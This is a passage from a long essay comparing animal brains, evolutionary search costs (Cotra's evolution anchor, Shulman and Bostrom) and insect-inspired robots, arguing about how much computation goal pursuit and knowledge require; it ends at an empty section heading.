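Comparing species is one way to see whether brain size matters, and neuron counts are a better measure than brain weight. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, which covers 251 species, finds that birds have brains about six times larger, and mammals about eight times larger, than expected for a reptile of the same body weight, and that both groups have more densely packed neurons.

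The most direct evidence linking neuron numbers to flexible behaviour comes from birds. Ornithologists have published thousands of reports of birds eating new foods or feeding in new ways, and researchers use the number of reports for each species as a measure of innovation. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a survey in which species with more neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, innovated more.

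There are several reasons for caution:

- The reports are anecdotes, and *Behavioral flexibility* objects to treating flexibility and problem-solving as the same thing. A species that many people watch will also have more reports unless researchers correct for this.
- The best measure of brain size changes from one group to another. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that innovation in birds goes with brain size relative to body size but not with absolute brain size, because of large birds with poor cognitive skills such as ostriches and turkeys. In primates, according to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, absolute size is a better predictor than relative size.
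- *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between brain size and innovation in 144 species (r = −0.05). All of them were alien species, which may be unusually adaptable, and a narrow sample can hide a trend.
- Emus, rheas and their relatives have very small brains for their size, yet *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* reports that they can innovate too.
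- Two species may solve the same problem with entirely different circuits, as Chittka, Rossiter and colleagues (2012), in *What is comparable in comparative cognition?*, point out, so equal scores need not mean equal computation.

Experiments that change brain size within one species avoid most of these problems. Researchers bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies, then taught females to choose between two and four symbols to get food. The large-brained fish scored better. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* answers two objections to this result. Large-brained fish might have been hungrier and so had more chances to learn, but they were no keener to feed. The fish might also have judged by the symbols' total area or individual size instead of their number. But in training, four small symbols covered the same total area as two large ones, and in the test all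 the symbols were the same size.

*A larger brain confers a benefit* reports that large-brained males also did better on a task that required learning the way to a mate, though it doesn't establish whether they perceived, learned or remembered better. Among insects, *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* reports that bee species with larger brains were better at learning to link a coloured strip with sugar. Larger brains therefore seem to help animals learn even without a large change in how the brain is arranged. But each test involved one simple task, so these results don't show whether larger brains let animals do many different tasks.

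### A rough scale from bee to human

We can estimate how storage and computing increase with brain size from two formulas:

storage in bits = synapses × 5

operations before maturity = synapses × 100 per second × seconds to maturity

The first assumes that each synapse stores about five bits. The second counts 100 operations per second for each synapse, as the cruder method in the previous section did for the bee.

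| Animal | Synapses | Time to maturity | Storage (bits) | Operations before maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10⁹ | 12 days | 5 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁰ | 4 months | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁹ |
| Cat | 1.2 × 10¹² | 8 months | 6 × 10¹² | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10¹² | 3 years | 10¹³ | 2 × 10²² |
| Human | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 30 years | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |

From bee to human, storage grows by a factor of about 200,000 and operations by a factor of about 200 million. The extra factor of a thousand comes entirely from humans taking longer to mature. The raven also exceeds the cat in operations mostly because it takes about five times as long to mature, while having less than twice as many synapses.

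The table doesn't show how much storage or processing each ability needs, though the order of the animals looks like good evidence that broader abilities need more of both. Both totals are multiples of the number of synapses, so they rise together whatever the synapses are for. Ranking the lizard above the bee is also a judgement, and few people have given them the same tasks. The synapse numbers for the lizard, cat and raven are guesses that assume a thousand synapses per neuron.

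The units are uncertain too. *Evolution of the human brain* cites a storage capacity of 1.25 × 10¹² bytes for the human brain, which is 10¹³ bits, a hundredth of the figure in the table. Replacing only the human figure would give humans about the same storage as ravens. Applying the same correction to every animal would not change the slope, so the ratios are more useful than the individual numbers. The operations column also leaves out evolution, which supplied much of what a bee knows before she hatches.

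### Knowing more, doing more and learning faster

"Generality" tends to combine three things that can vary separately: how much an animal knows, how many kinds of task it can do, and how quickly it can learn a new one.

Knowing more takes more storage, as the Kenyon cells show. Insects with more demanding foraging tend to have larger mushroom bodies. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* (Lihoreau, Latty and Chittka, 2012) describes a comparison of 22 species of wasps, bees and their relatives, in which large mushroom bodies appeared about 90 million years before social life. They arose when plant-feeding wasps began to lay their eggs in other insects, which probably required them to remember places. Scarab beetles that eat many kinds of food also have larger mushroom bodies than those that eat few.

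An animal may need very little extra computing for a new kind of task if it can reuse the eyes, compass and legs it already has. Some *Polistes* wasps recognise one another's faces, yet the visual parts of their brains are no larger than those of close relatives that cannot. Anatomists found no special pathways for the waggle dance when they compared honeybee workers with queens, drones and species that don't dance. Lihoreau and colleagues suggest that small changes to existing circuits were enough in both cases. This weakens the fourth step, because a long list of abilities does not by itself imply a lot of computing.

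An animal that learns one task quickly may not learn others quickly. *Polistes* wasps learn normal faces better than they learn arbitrary patterns or faces with the antennae removed. They can learn a face they have never seen, but their skill is specialized for faces.

Dornhaus contrasts two kinds of bee to show the drawbacks of quick learning. Some solitary bees in the American Southwest feed on a single species of cactus and know by instinct what its flowers look like and how to handle them. They waste little time and make few mistakes. A bumblebee can learn to get food from almost any flower, as well as from the tunnels and mazes that scientists build. But a young bumblebee may spend a long time learning what a flower is and how to open each type. Learning is worthwhile in surroundings that change, but not so fast that what an animal learns is soon useless. The drawbacks of generality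 here are mostly extra foraging time and mistakes, which counts of neurons or operations don't include.

The strongest part of step 4 is therefore the claim that knowing a lot takes a lot of storage. The range of tasks an animal can do is a poor measure of the computing power it needs. Learning an unfamiliar task quickly is closest to what people usually mean by general intelligence, but it is also the ability for which small-brained animals provide the least evidence.

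### Where the goal gets its content

In this argument, knowledge and goal pursuit have separate computing requirements. They clearly do for steering, because the fly's steering circuit turns it towards whatever angle the goal signal represents, whether or not that angle leads to an odour.

Most goals of small-brained animals depend on a few inherited cues, such as a sweet taste, the smell of nestmates or the density of bacteria. These cues take almost no computation to use because evolution has already matched them to what the animal needs, but the match can fail. *C. elegans* picks food patches by the density of bacterial cells and sometimes chooses a strain on which it lays fewer eggs. The reed warbler feeds whatever chick is in its nest, even a cuckoo.

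A bird could use the same feedback loop to feed whatever is in its nest or to raise its own young, but the second goal requires it to know what its young look like. Any system that corrects itself needs some measure of how far it is from its goal, and for some goals that measure takes a great deal of knowledge. An ant can easily measure how far she is from home with a home vector, which consists of one angle and one distance. A digger wasp has to open the burrow, look at the larva and recognise whether it has parasites.

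Learning only partly widens the range of goals an animal can pursue. Bees can learn to seek a colour, a displaced tab or a ball in the middle of a platform, but in those experiments each led to sugar, so the bees were still judging what to seek by their built-in taste for it.

An animal that already knows what flowers, nests and larvae are like can probably reuse that knowledge for a new goal with little extra computation, just as a fly switches between its sugar and water memories with a couple of multiplications. This is the best argument for counting the computation needed for knowledge separately from the computation needed for goal pursuit. But it makes the third step conditional, since goal pursuit takes little computation only once the system can recognise what it is aiming at. Insects rely on inherited cues for much of that recognition, whereas a language model has to understand a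 written goal before it can pursue it.

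## What it cost evolution to find the circuits

A bee's brain does little computing, but natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to find its wiring. This is the main objection to the claim that goal pursuit takes little computing power. How strong the objection is depends on how big the search was and how much of it anyone would need to repeat.

### Behaviour that comes with the genome

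Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most of what insects and other short-lived animals do is innate. Suppose two species reach the same adult skill, but one is born with 98% of it, while the other is born with 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive and they breed sooner.

Learning is worthwhile for things that can't be encoded in genes ahead of time. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Likewise, the honeybee inherits the means of finding her way back to her hive, but she learns where it is during her twenty minutes of flights around it.

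The inherited part has to fit into a genome. Zador estimates how much information it would take to list every connection in a brain. Each entry has to identify the target neuron, which takes log₂(number of neurons) bits.

- The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. At 8 bits each, the list takes about 7 kilobytes, which its genome could easily hold.
- A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so each entry takes 37 bits. With 10¹⁴ connections, the list takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly half a million times what the human genome can hold.

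The bee falls between the two. If she has a million neurons and half a billion synapses, listing her connections takes 20 bits per synapse, or 10 billion bits in total. An insect genome of 100 million base pairs holds 200 million bits, a fiftieth as many. The real gap is smaller because insect neurons often make several synapses with the same partner.

Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Since the genome can't list the connections, it has to encode rules for growing them, and a short rule can wire a brain of any size. The fly's steering circuit looks like the product of such a rule, because it repeats nearly the same pattern across twelve columns. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, restate the puzzle in terms of artificial networks to study it quantitatively.

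### Why a short recipe can be expensive to find

One of Zador's examples of a short rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction fits in a sentence, but following it takes an enormous number of games. The length of a recipe is therefore a poor guide to the work of finding it.

Suppose a design consists of 20 yes-or-no choices. If only the complete design does anything useful, a searcher has to try about half of the million or so combinations on average. If each correct choice helps by itself, the searcher can settle them one at a time in about 20 tries, even though the design is just as long. Similarly, the bumblebees' puzzle box was hard because the first of the two pushes brought no reward.

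Shulman and Bostrom (2012) make a similar distinction in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, which examines whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that engineers can build an equivalent. In one scenario, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence. In the other, workable designs are rare and no such path leads to them.

Evolution must have found insect brains by following paths on which intermediate designs were already useful, or at least did little harm, because it can't have tried every possibility. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, while the number of possible genomes of 100 million base pairs is about 60 million digits long.

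The fly's steering circuit seems to have had such a path. In the simplified model, any shift in the wiring between 0 and 180 degrees turns the fly the right way, and the size of the shift affects only how hard it turns. An ancestor with a shift of only 10 degrees would have steered towards its goal about a fifth as hard as one with a shift of 67.5 degrees. Selection could then have increased the shift gradually. The model doesn't explain where the compass and the goal signal came from, and these may have been harder to evolve.

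### Multiplying it out

A crude way to put a number on the search is to count all the computing that animals' nervous systems have ever done:

search cost = animals alive at one time × FLOP/s per animal × seconds of evolution

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. She called it the evolution anchor. She assumed that the typical animal was a roundworm doing about 10,000 FLOP/s, that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, and that nervous systems had existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds:

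10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This total is about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ times the computation used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reaches the same total with 10²⁰ animals at 10⁵ FLOP/s each. Duration is the least uncertain of the three inputs. Cotra dates the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and using that figure would only double the total.

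The compute per animal matters much more. The table replaces Cotra's worms with other animals. Shulman and Bostrom give the figure of 10¹⁹ insects and suggest that most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. The brain estimates use Shor's method, which gives 13 billion FLOP/s for a bee. Every row assumes 10¹⁶ seconds.

| Animals | Number alive | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
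| Roundworms, Cotra's estimate | 10²¹ | 10⁴ | 10⁴¹ |
| Roundworms, Shor's method | 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| Insects with 5,000 neurons | 10¹⁹ | 6.5 × 10⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁴² |
| Insects with fruit-fly brains | 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Insects with bee brains | 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| As many bee brains as Cotra's roundworms | 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |

Using the bee's figure in Cotra's formula raises the answer by a factor of 1.3 million, but that assumes a hundred times as many bees as there are insects. With a realistic number of insects, the factor is 13,000. Part of that increase comes from the method, because Shor counts computation inside each neuron and Cotra counts only signals at synapses. Applying Shor's method to the worms raises their total 300-fold.

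The last three rows seem too high given the energy available to animals. Plants store energy at roughly 10¹⁴ watts, and almost all animals live on that energy. A human brain does perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, or 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. If all the energy plants stored over 10¹⁶ seconds had powered brains that efficient, they would have done 5 × 10⁴³ FLOP. Real animals eat only some of the plant growth and spend only a little of their energy on their brains. Unless insect brains are far more efficient than human ones, the true total is well below 5 × 10⁴³ FLOP, so the bee estimate probably raises Cotra's answer by two orders of magnitude at most.

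Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, also start from energy but reach lower ceilings. They convert the sunlight Earth has received into computation and get 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the brain's rate of energy use, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the whole body's. These figures are hard to reproduce, because Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, which over the same period and at the brain's rate would allow nearly 10⁴⁷ FLOP. They published the paper as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked, so it is weak evidence that Cotra's number is too high.

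Cotra's assumption that worms dominate the total is also doubtful. Even at her rate of about one FLOP/s per synapse, 10¹⁹ insects with the fruit fly's 54.5 million mapped synapses each would do about 50 times as much computing as the worms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* agrees with her that other animals are a rounding error (and gives her total as 10⁴⁵, apparently by mistake).

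### The wider range in Shulman and Bostrom

Shulman and Bostrom assume 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, or 10²⁴ neurons in total, and multiply by ten to include all other animals. They estimate that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to simulate these 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution in a one-year run.

Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about how much detail a simulated neuron needs. A very simple neuron model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a standard model of the cell's electrical currents takes 1.2 million. Splitting the cell into many compartments adds three or four orders of magnitude, while treating groups of neurons as single units removes two or three.

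To compare the range with Cotra's total, we multiply it by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, which gives 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The low end seems to be miscalculated, because the stated inputs give 10³⁴ FLOP/s instead of 10³¹, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Cotra's estimate therefore lies just below the corrected range. The top of the range exceeds the energy ceiling by nearly eight orders of magnitude, which is possible only because simulating a neuron in such detail takes far more arithmetic than the neuron's own work amounts to.

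In 2012 the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years, so a century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude and just reach the low end of the printed range, 10³¹ FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that rerunning evolution by brute force is out of reach.

### What a search could leave out

Nobody would need to repeat most of this work. Astral Codex Ten treats Cotra's total as an extreme upper bound, since it includes evolution that human intelligence may not have needed, such as that of Australia's marsupials. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. An estimate for goal pursuit in insects should also cover a much shorter period. All the major insect groups have a central complex, so their common ancestor, which lived more than 400 million years ago, probably had one too. Stopping there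 cuts Cotra's 600 million years by two thirds.

A search can also test a design without simulating an animal's whole brain for its whole life. The simplified steering model takes about a 250,000th of the arithmetic of a fly's brain. If each test also lasted 1,000 seconds instead of a million, searching for the steering circuit would take less than a hundred-millionth of the computing needed to simulate complete flies. But the searcher would have to know which part to isolate and what signals to feed it, which biologists learned by studying flies that had already evolved.

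Evolution also does much that doesn't improve brains. It shapes immune systems, keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and doesn't favour better thinking when the extra energy or slower growth outweighs the benefit. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. This reply is weaker for goal pursuit than for human intelligence, because finding food and getting home affect survival directly, so selection acted on them much of the time.

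However, Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, so *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum post, argues that it is not a true upper bound. One reader replied that one graphics card for each human-sized creature might be enough. That would mean 10 billion cards running at 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, which would raise Cotra's total by only half. A perfect physical simulation would take vastly more, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the most lifelike surroundings are the best ones for evolving intelligence.

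### Copying the answer or using a better search

Copying the search's result, as some roboticists do with insect circuits, is the least computationally demanding way to avoid the search. For example, Schreiber and colleagues tuned a homing network using 4,800 simulated flights, a total of about 1.8 million seconds of simulated time. At 5,000 FLOP/s, that is about 10¹⁰ FLOP, which is 31 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. This comparison overstates the savings from copying because the bee model already had its compass and speed signals, and the researchers took its layout from a real bee's brain.

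Engineers can also search more efficiently than evolution. Suppose a network has half a billion connections, and we want to know whether to strengthen or weaken each one. Changing them one at a time would take half a billion test runs. The backward pass used to train artificial networks gives the same information with about as much computation as three runs. Natural selection gets much less information from each life, mainly the number of offspring. But it tests many mutations at once, and sex reshuffles them, so its disadvantage is smaller than the gap between half a billion runs and three.

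The backward pass only shows which small changes would help, so training can still miss a useful design if similar designs aren't useful. Training also usually adjusts a network's connections directly, whereas evolution adjusts the rules that grow a brain. Marshall and Barron doubt that engineers have an encoding as robust and easy to evolve as the genetic one. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, artificial evolution has not yet matched nature's ability to systematically discover powerful network designs.

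Zador adds that training an artificial network from scratch has to do the work of both evolution and learning. In animals, evolution is a slow outer loop that sets up the brain, and learning is a fast inner loop within each life. It is therefore misleading to compare the network's training with only the bee's twenty minutes of orientation flights and conclude that the bee needs less computation to learn.

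### Evidence from repeated evolution

When similar abilities evolve several times independently, which biologists call convergent evolution, they are probably not rare accidents. Shulman and Bostrom's main example is the octopus. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also capable tool users.

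Insects and mammals share a wormlike ancestor, and their brains have evolved separately since. Both can hold a goal internally and find their way back to a remembered place. The evidence for convergent evolution is therefore better for these abilities than for human-level intelligence, which evolved only once.

Separate lines may still have inherited something important. The eyes of humans, octopuses and flies differ greatly, but they all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same control genes, which their common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure feature of that ancestor's nervous system could likewise have made later brains possible, and could have been very hard to evolve. Similar behaviour can also come from different designs, some of which may be impossible to extend. An octopus's way of solving problems might not scale up to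 human intelligence, just as getting better at chess doesn't turn a chess program into a general thinker.

### Only successes have observers

People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Even if this happened on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone asking how hard it was would be on one of those planets. So the fact that human intelligence evolved doesn't show that it was easy, and the full amount of search required could include all the planets where the search failed.

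How far this weakens the evidence depends on a disputed question about probability. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers of some kind, such as all intelligent beings. Finding a trait that intelligence requires is then no evidence of how easily it evolves, because every observer would find it in their own past. Traits that intelligence doesn't require are still informative, and Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. If it exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds in favor of 100% by a hundred.

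Insects are not our ancestors, so their circuits for holding a course, like echolocation but unlike human intelligence, were presumably not necessary for observers to evolve. The exception would be observers who depended on insects with those circuits, for example for pollination. Observer selection therefore does little to weaken the evidence that insects' goal circuits were easy to evolve once nervous systems existed. It remains a problem for whatever insects and humans inherited from their common ancestor, including nerve cells.

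The alternative, the Self-Indication Assumption, favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If easy evolution produces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, the assumption makes it that many times more likely, almost regardless of other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable.

The timing of evolution gives some information about human ancestry that doesn't depend on this second assumption. Call a step "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among planets that complete *n* hard steps while habitable, the share that finish within a fraction *f* of the habitable period is *f* ⁿ. Earth is about 80% of the way through its habitable period, with roughly a billion years left. With seven hard steps, only about a fifth of successful planets would have finished this early, so there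 were probably no more than about seven. The same reasoning makes it very likely that at most one has occurred since humans split from chimpanzees. It doesn't show whether nervous systems were one of the hard steps.

### Which cost each step needs

| Step of the argument | Cost that matters | What the animals show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Small brains pursue goals robustly | Neither | Behaviour is the evidence |
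| 2. Small brains do little computing | Running | Well supported |
| 3. Goal pursuit is computationally cheap | Running, if "cheap" means cheap to do. Search too, if it means cheap to obtain | Cheap to do. The search cost has only a loose upper bound |
| 4. Knowledge and generality are not cheap | Storage and running for knowledge. Search for generality | Good evidence on storage, little on the search |
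| 5. The same holds for trained AI systems | Search, because training is a search, then running | No direct evidence |

The objection therefore doesn't affect the second step, and it affects the third only for someone who doesn't already have the bee's wiring. Running that wiring takes little compute. Someone who starts with a random network also needs to know how much compute the search takes, and the bound of 10⁴¹ FLOP is too loose to show whether that is a lot or a little. The fifth step needs a comparison as well, because a search for goal pursuit could take a lot of compute and still take less than acquiring broad knowledge.

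## Robots built on insect principles

Engineers who copy an insect's method start with one that already works. If getting home takes little computing, a robot that uses this method should be able to do it with a very small computer. Several teams have built such robots, and researchers can count the arithmetic operations their chips perform, which they can't do for a brain.

De Croon, Dupeyroux and colleagues (2022) give the usual statement of the principles in *Insect-inspired AI for autonomous robots*. They admire insects for their parsimony, meaning simple but robust solutions that need little energy, weight and computing.

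One way to reduce the computing a robot needs is to let its body do some of the work. Robotic flies first produced more lift than their own weight after engineers removed the mechanism that set the wing angle, so that the wings rotated passively. The Smellicopter, a small drone that uses a live moth antenna to find the source of a smell, has fins that turn it into the wind like a weathervane, so it needs no wind sensor.

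Movement can also simplify what the brain has to do. Many flying insects hold their heads steady while their bodies turn, so the image moves across the eye only because the insect is travelling. Unlike motion caused by turning, this motion shows how far away objects are. Ants turn on the spot to find the most familiar view, so they don't have to rotate a remembered picture in their heads.

The third saving comes from doing without a detailed model of the world. Most mobile robots use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), building a precise map while working out their own position on it. A map of a single room can take hundreds of megabytes. An insect-style robot instead combines several simple behaviours, each connecting a few sensors to an action. Its designers also give it an easier problem to solve. One swarm of tiny exploring drones could run on microcontrollers because each drone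 was required only to find its way back to base.

In 2022 de Croon and colleagues wrote that no study had yet shown insect-inspired navigation working robustly over long distances in large, real surroundings.

### Three machines that go home

The oldest of the three is AntBot, a six-legged walking robot that Dupeyroux, Viollet and Serres presented in 2019. It weighs 2.3 kilograms and runs on a Raspberry Pi 2B, a small hobby computer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robot Attempts to Navigate as Well as a Tiny Desert Ant*. AntBot copies the desert ant's path integration using a stride counter, an optic-flow sensor and a compass that detects polarised ultraviolet light.

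AntBot's two light sensors have only 14 pixels between them. Twelve measure optic flow. The other two sit under rotating polarising filters, and the changes in their brightness as the filters turn reveal the direction of polarisation. *AntBot*, the main paper on the robot, rates this compass as equivalent to two arrays of 374 light sensors, so rotating the filters replaces hundreds of sensors.

A shorter paper, also called *AntBot*, describes 130 homing runs in which the team tested five versions of path integration. The version that used all the ant's cues missed home by an average of 0.67% of the distance travelled. The team also gives the error as 7 centimetres, which implies journeys of about ten metres. AntBot had no memory of views that it could use to correct its position, so its error would have grown on longer trips.

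*Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon, 2024) describes a 56-gram drone that adds that memory. The drone processes its camera images on a microcontroller with 192 kilobytes of working memory and a 168-megahertz clock. The chip does at most about 170 million FLOP/s, a little over 1% of Shor's central estimate for a bee's brain.

On the way out, the drone stores a panoramic view every metre or two, along with the movements between them. It averages each column of pixels, which leaves a ring of light and dark around the horizon, and keeps only the broadest variations in that ring, so each view takes 16 bytes. On the way back, the drone flies by path integration to where the next view should be, then moves in the direction that makes its current view more like the stored one. Once the two match, the drone can correct most of the error that has built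 up in its position estimate.

For a 56-metre route, the drone stored 31 views, which took up 496 bytes. Storing the movements between them brought the total to 0.65 kilobytes. When the drone relied on views alone, it had to store one every 25 centimetres, which would take about 3.6 kilobytes for the same route, and it flew so slowly that the battery ran out before it got back.

The drone followed routes of up to about 100 metres. In a separate test of homing to one stored view, it came within about half a metre in eight of nine runs. But it has to retrace its outward route, which must stay free of obstacles, and it has nothing to match on blank corridor walls. In MAVLab's *Ant insights lead to robot navigation breakthrough*, de Croon says the drone makes no map and can only return to its starting point, but he thinks that is enough for jobs such as checking stock in a warehouse.

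Bee-Nav, the best recent example, flies straight home instead of retracing its route (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*). The drone first makes a short flight around home, as a young bee does. During this flight, path integration supplies an arrow pointing home for each camera image, and a small neural network learns to produce the arrow from the image alone, so nobody has to label the images. The drone can then fly far away and use path integration to come straight back. If it arrives anywhere inside the area it has learned, the network guides it the rest of the way.

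The network's arrows can be quite inaccurate. A short step in a direction that is wrong by an angle *e* still brings the drone closer by

length of step × cos(*e*)

With a heading error of 40 degrees, each step takes the drone 77% as far toward home as a perfectly aimed one, and the drone moves away from home only if the error exceeds 90 degrees. In simulation, errors inside the learned area stayed below about 40 degrees.

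The learned area must be large enough that the drone ends up inside it despite errors in path integration. With the real drone's errors, 99% of simulated returns ended inside a circle with 3.84% of the whole flight area, or about a fifth of its radius. A more accurate method that included a compass reduced the required area to 0.24%, or a twentieth of the radius, which suggests how much an insect gains from its sky compass.

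The table compares the three machines.

| | AntBot | Route-following drone | Bee-Nav drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Raspberry Pi 2B | STM32F4 microcontroller | Raspberry Pi 4 |
| Memory for the way home | A home vector, no views | 0.65 kB for a 56 m route | A 3.4 kB or 42.3 kB network |
| Journey | About 10 m | Up to about 100 m | Up to 600 m |
| Error | 7 cm | About 0.5 m when homing to one view | Within 0.5 m on all flights of 30–110 m and 70% of flights of 200–600 m |

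The Raspberry Pi 4 can do roughly ten billion FLOP/s, about the same as Shor's central estimate for a whole bee brain. But Bee-Nav's networks are tiny, and its designers weren't trying to use the smallest possible computer. In a report published by Nature (2026), a referee thought the demonstrations were the first on this scale for lightweight robots that fly out and back by sight.

### Controllers that learn

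Bee-Nav copies a bee's strategy but not her neural circuits. Its network is a standard engineering type and outperformed a learner modelled on the mushroom body. Ou and colleagues trained it mostly on a MacBook Air after the learning flight. A laptop like that does at most a few trillion FLOP/s, so even an hour of training would take no more than about 10¹⁶ FLOP. Shor's central rate for a bee's brain gives a similar total over the 12 days she takes to mature. Training on the drone itself also worked. In a 10-metre arena, all 48 homing flights ended within half a metre of home, whether the network was trained on the laptop or the drone.

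Few controllers keep an insect's actual wiring. The clearest example of how much training such a controller needs is the homing circuit that Schreiber and colleagues put on a brain-like chip. Before tuning, its 18 neurons brought a simulated bee back to an average position that missed home by 4.9% of the typical outward distance. Half an hour of tuning adjusted 26 connection strengths and cut the miss to 1.0%. The copied wiring supplied most of the ability, and the tuning made up for irregularities in the chip.

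A more ambitious controller started from a complete connectome and learned to move a simulated fly's body. To find out how much practice the wiring saves, an experimenter has to train a copy with scrambled wiring and compare how much practice each one needs. Good final performance doesn't show that the wiring helped, since a large network with no insect wiring can also learn to walk with enough practice.

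Training can also find an insect-like solution without starting from an insect circuit. Rajbhandari, Veda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation*, trained simulated drones to fly through tunnels with pillars in the way. The drones received only optic flow as input, and were rewarded for forward progress and penalized for crashing. Each drone trained for 102,400 steps of 0.05 seconds, or about 85 minutes of simulated flight. All four drones, trained separately, learned to keep to the middle of the open space, as bees do in tunnels, and to respond most strongly to the edges of nearby obstacles.

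However, the simulator calculated the optic flow exactly, from the true distance to every object. The drones flew at a fixed height, and other software turned their commands into stable flight, so training only had to determine where they should go. The researchers had already decided what a drone would sense, what it could do and what would count as success.

Some trained controllers also run on real flying robots. *Insect-inspired AI for autonomous robots* describes a network of only 35 spiking neurons, running on Intel's brain-like Loihi chip, that landed a flying robot using optic flow. *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation* (2026) reports putting a trained navigation network on a Loihi chip aboard a small drone.

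### Whether robots need transformers

Marshall and Barron take insects as evidence that robots based on transformers use far more computing than autonomy requires. A good object detector has 10 million to 80 million weights, while the Llama 3.1 models have 8 billion to 405 billion. Even a slimmed-down version with 8 billion weights can need 20 to 100 gigabytes of memory, so such robots often depend on a wireless link to a bigger computer. The training data are also expensive, because developers have to collect them with real robots or pay for the computing to simulate them.

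They attribute the insect's advantage to the structure of its brain. In a bee, each region suits the information it handles, such as the pattern of polarised light in the sky. A transformer starts without this specialisation, so it is flexible but has to learn the regularities of the world from data. They also expect transformers to be unreliable outside their training data, and note that a mistake that is only annoying from a chatbot could injure someone if a robot made it.

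The counterargument is that a bee's brain solves a different problem. Developers hope that one large model will let a robot do many jobs in places it has never seen. An early example is RT-2, which Google DeepMind trained on pictures and text from the web as well as robot demonstrations, and presented in 2023. It controlled a robot arm by following instructions in ordinary language. When told to pick up the bag that was about to fall off the table, it could identify the right bag. With objects and surroundings that were not in its robot training, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

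The largest version had 55 billion weights, ran on remote computers and chose one to three actions a second. Each action took eight tokens. At two operations per weight for each token, three actions a second need about 2.6 trillion FLOP/s, not counting image processing. That is about 200 times Shor's central estimate for a bee.

RT-2 learned from the web what objects are and what instructions mean, but its arm could still make only the kinds of movement in its demonstrations. So most of the extra computing went into identifying the goal.

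Marshall and Barron are therefore right about flying home, and a transformer would be wasted on van Dijk's drone. But no insect fetches whatever a person names, so insects aren't evidence that RT-2's computing was unnecessary. Marshall and Barron allow that transformers might supply the "higher" functions of a robot whose foundations come from natural brains, which would be a sensible division of labour.

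Barron's own later work used training to make a model more general. Hines, Nordström and Barron (2026), in *A neuromorphic model of the insect visual system for natural image processing*, point out that earlier models of the mushroom body work only for the images and tasks they were designed for. To build a model that handles any image, they kept the order of the insect's visual stages but set the connections with standard machine learning, using 100,000 small photographs of 200 kinds of thing. They trained the model to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same photograph and different codes to different photographs. Its output is a pattern across 1,024 model Kenyon cells, with about 50 active at a time, which the team could use to recognise flowers as well as places. They acknowledge that real insects may not learn this way.

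### What the insect can still do

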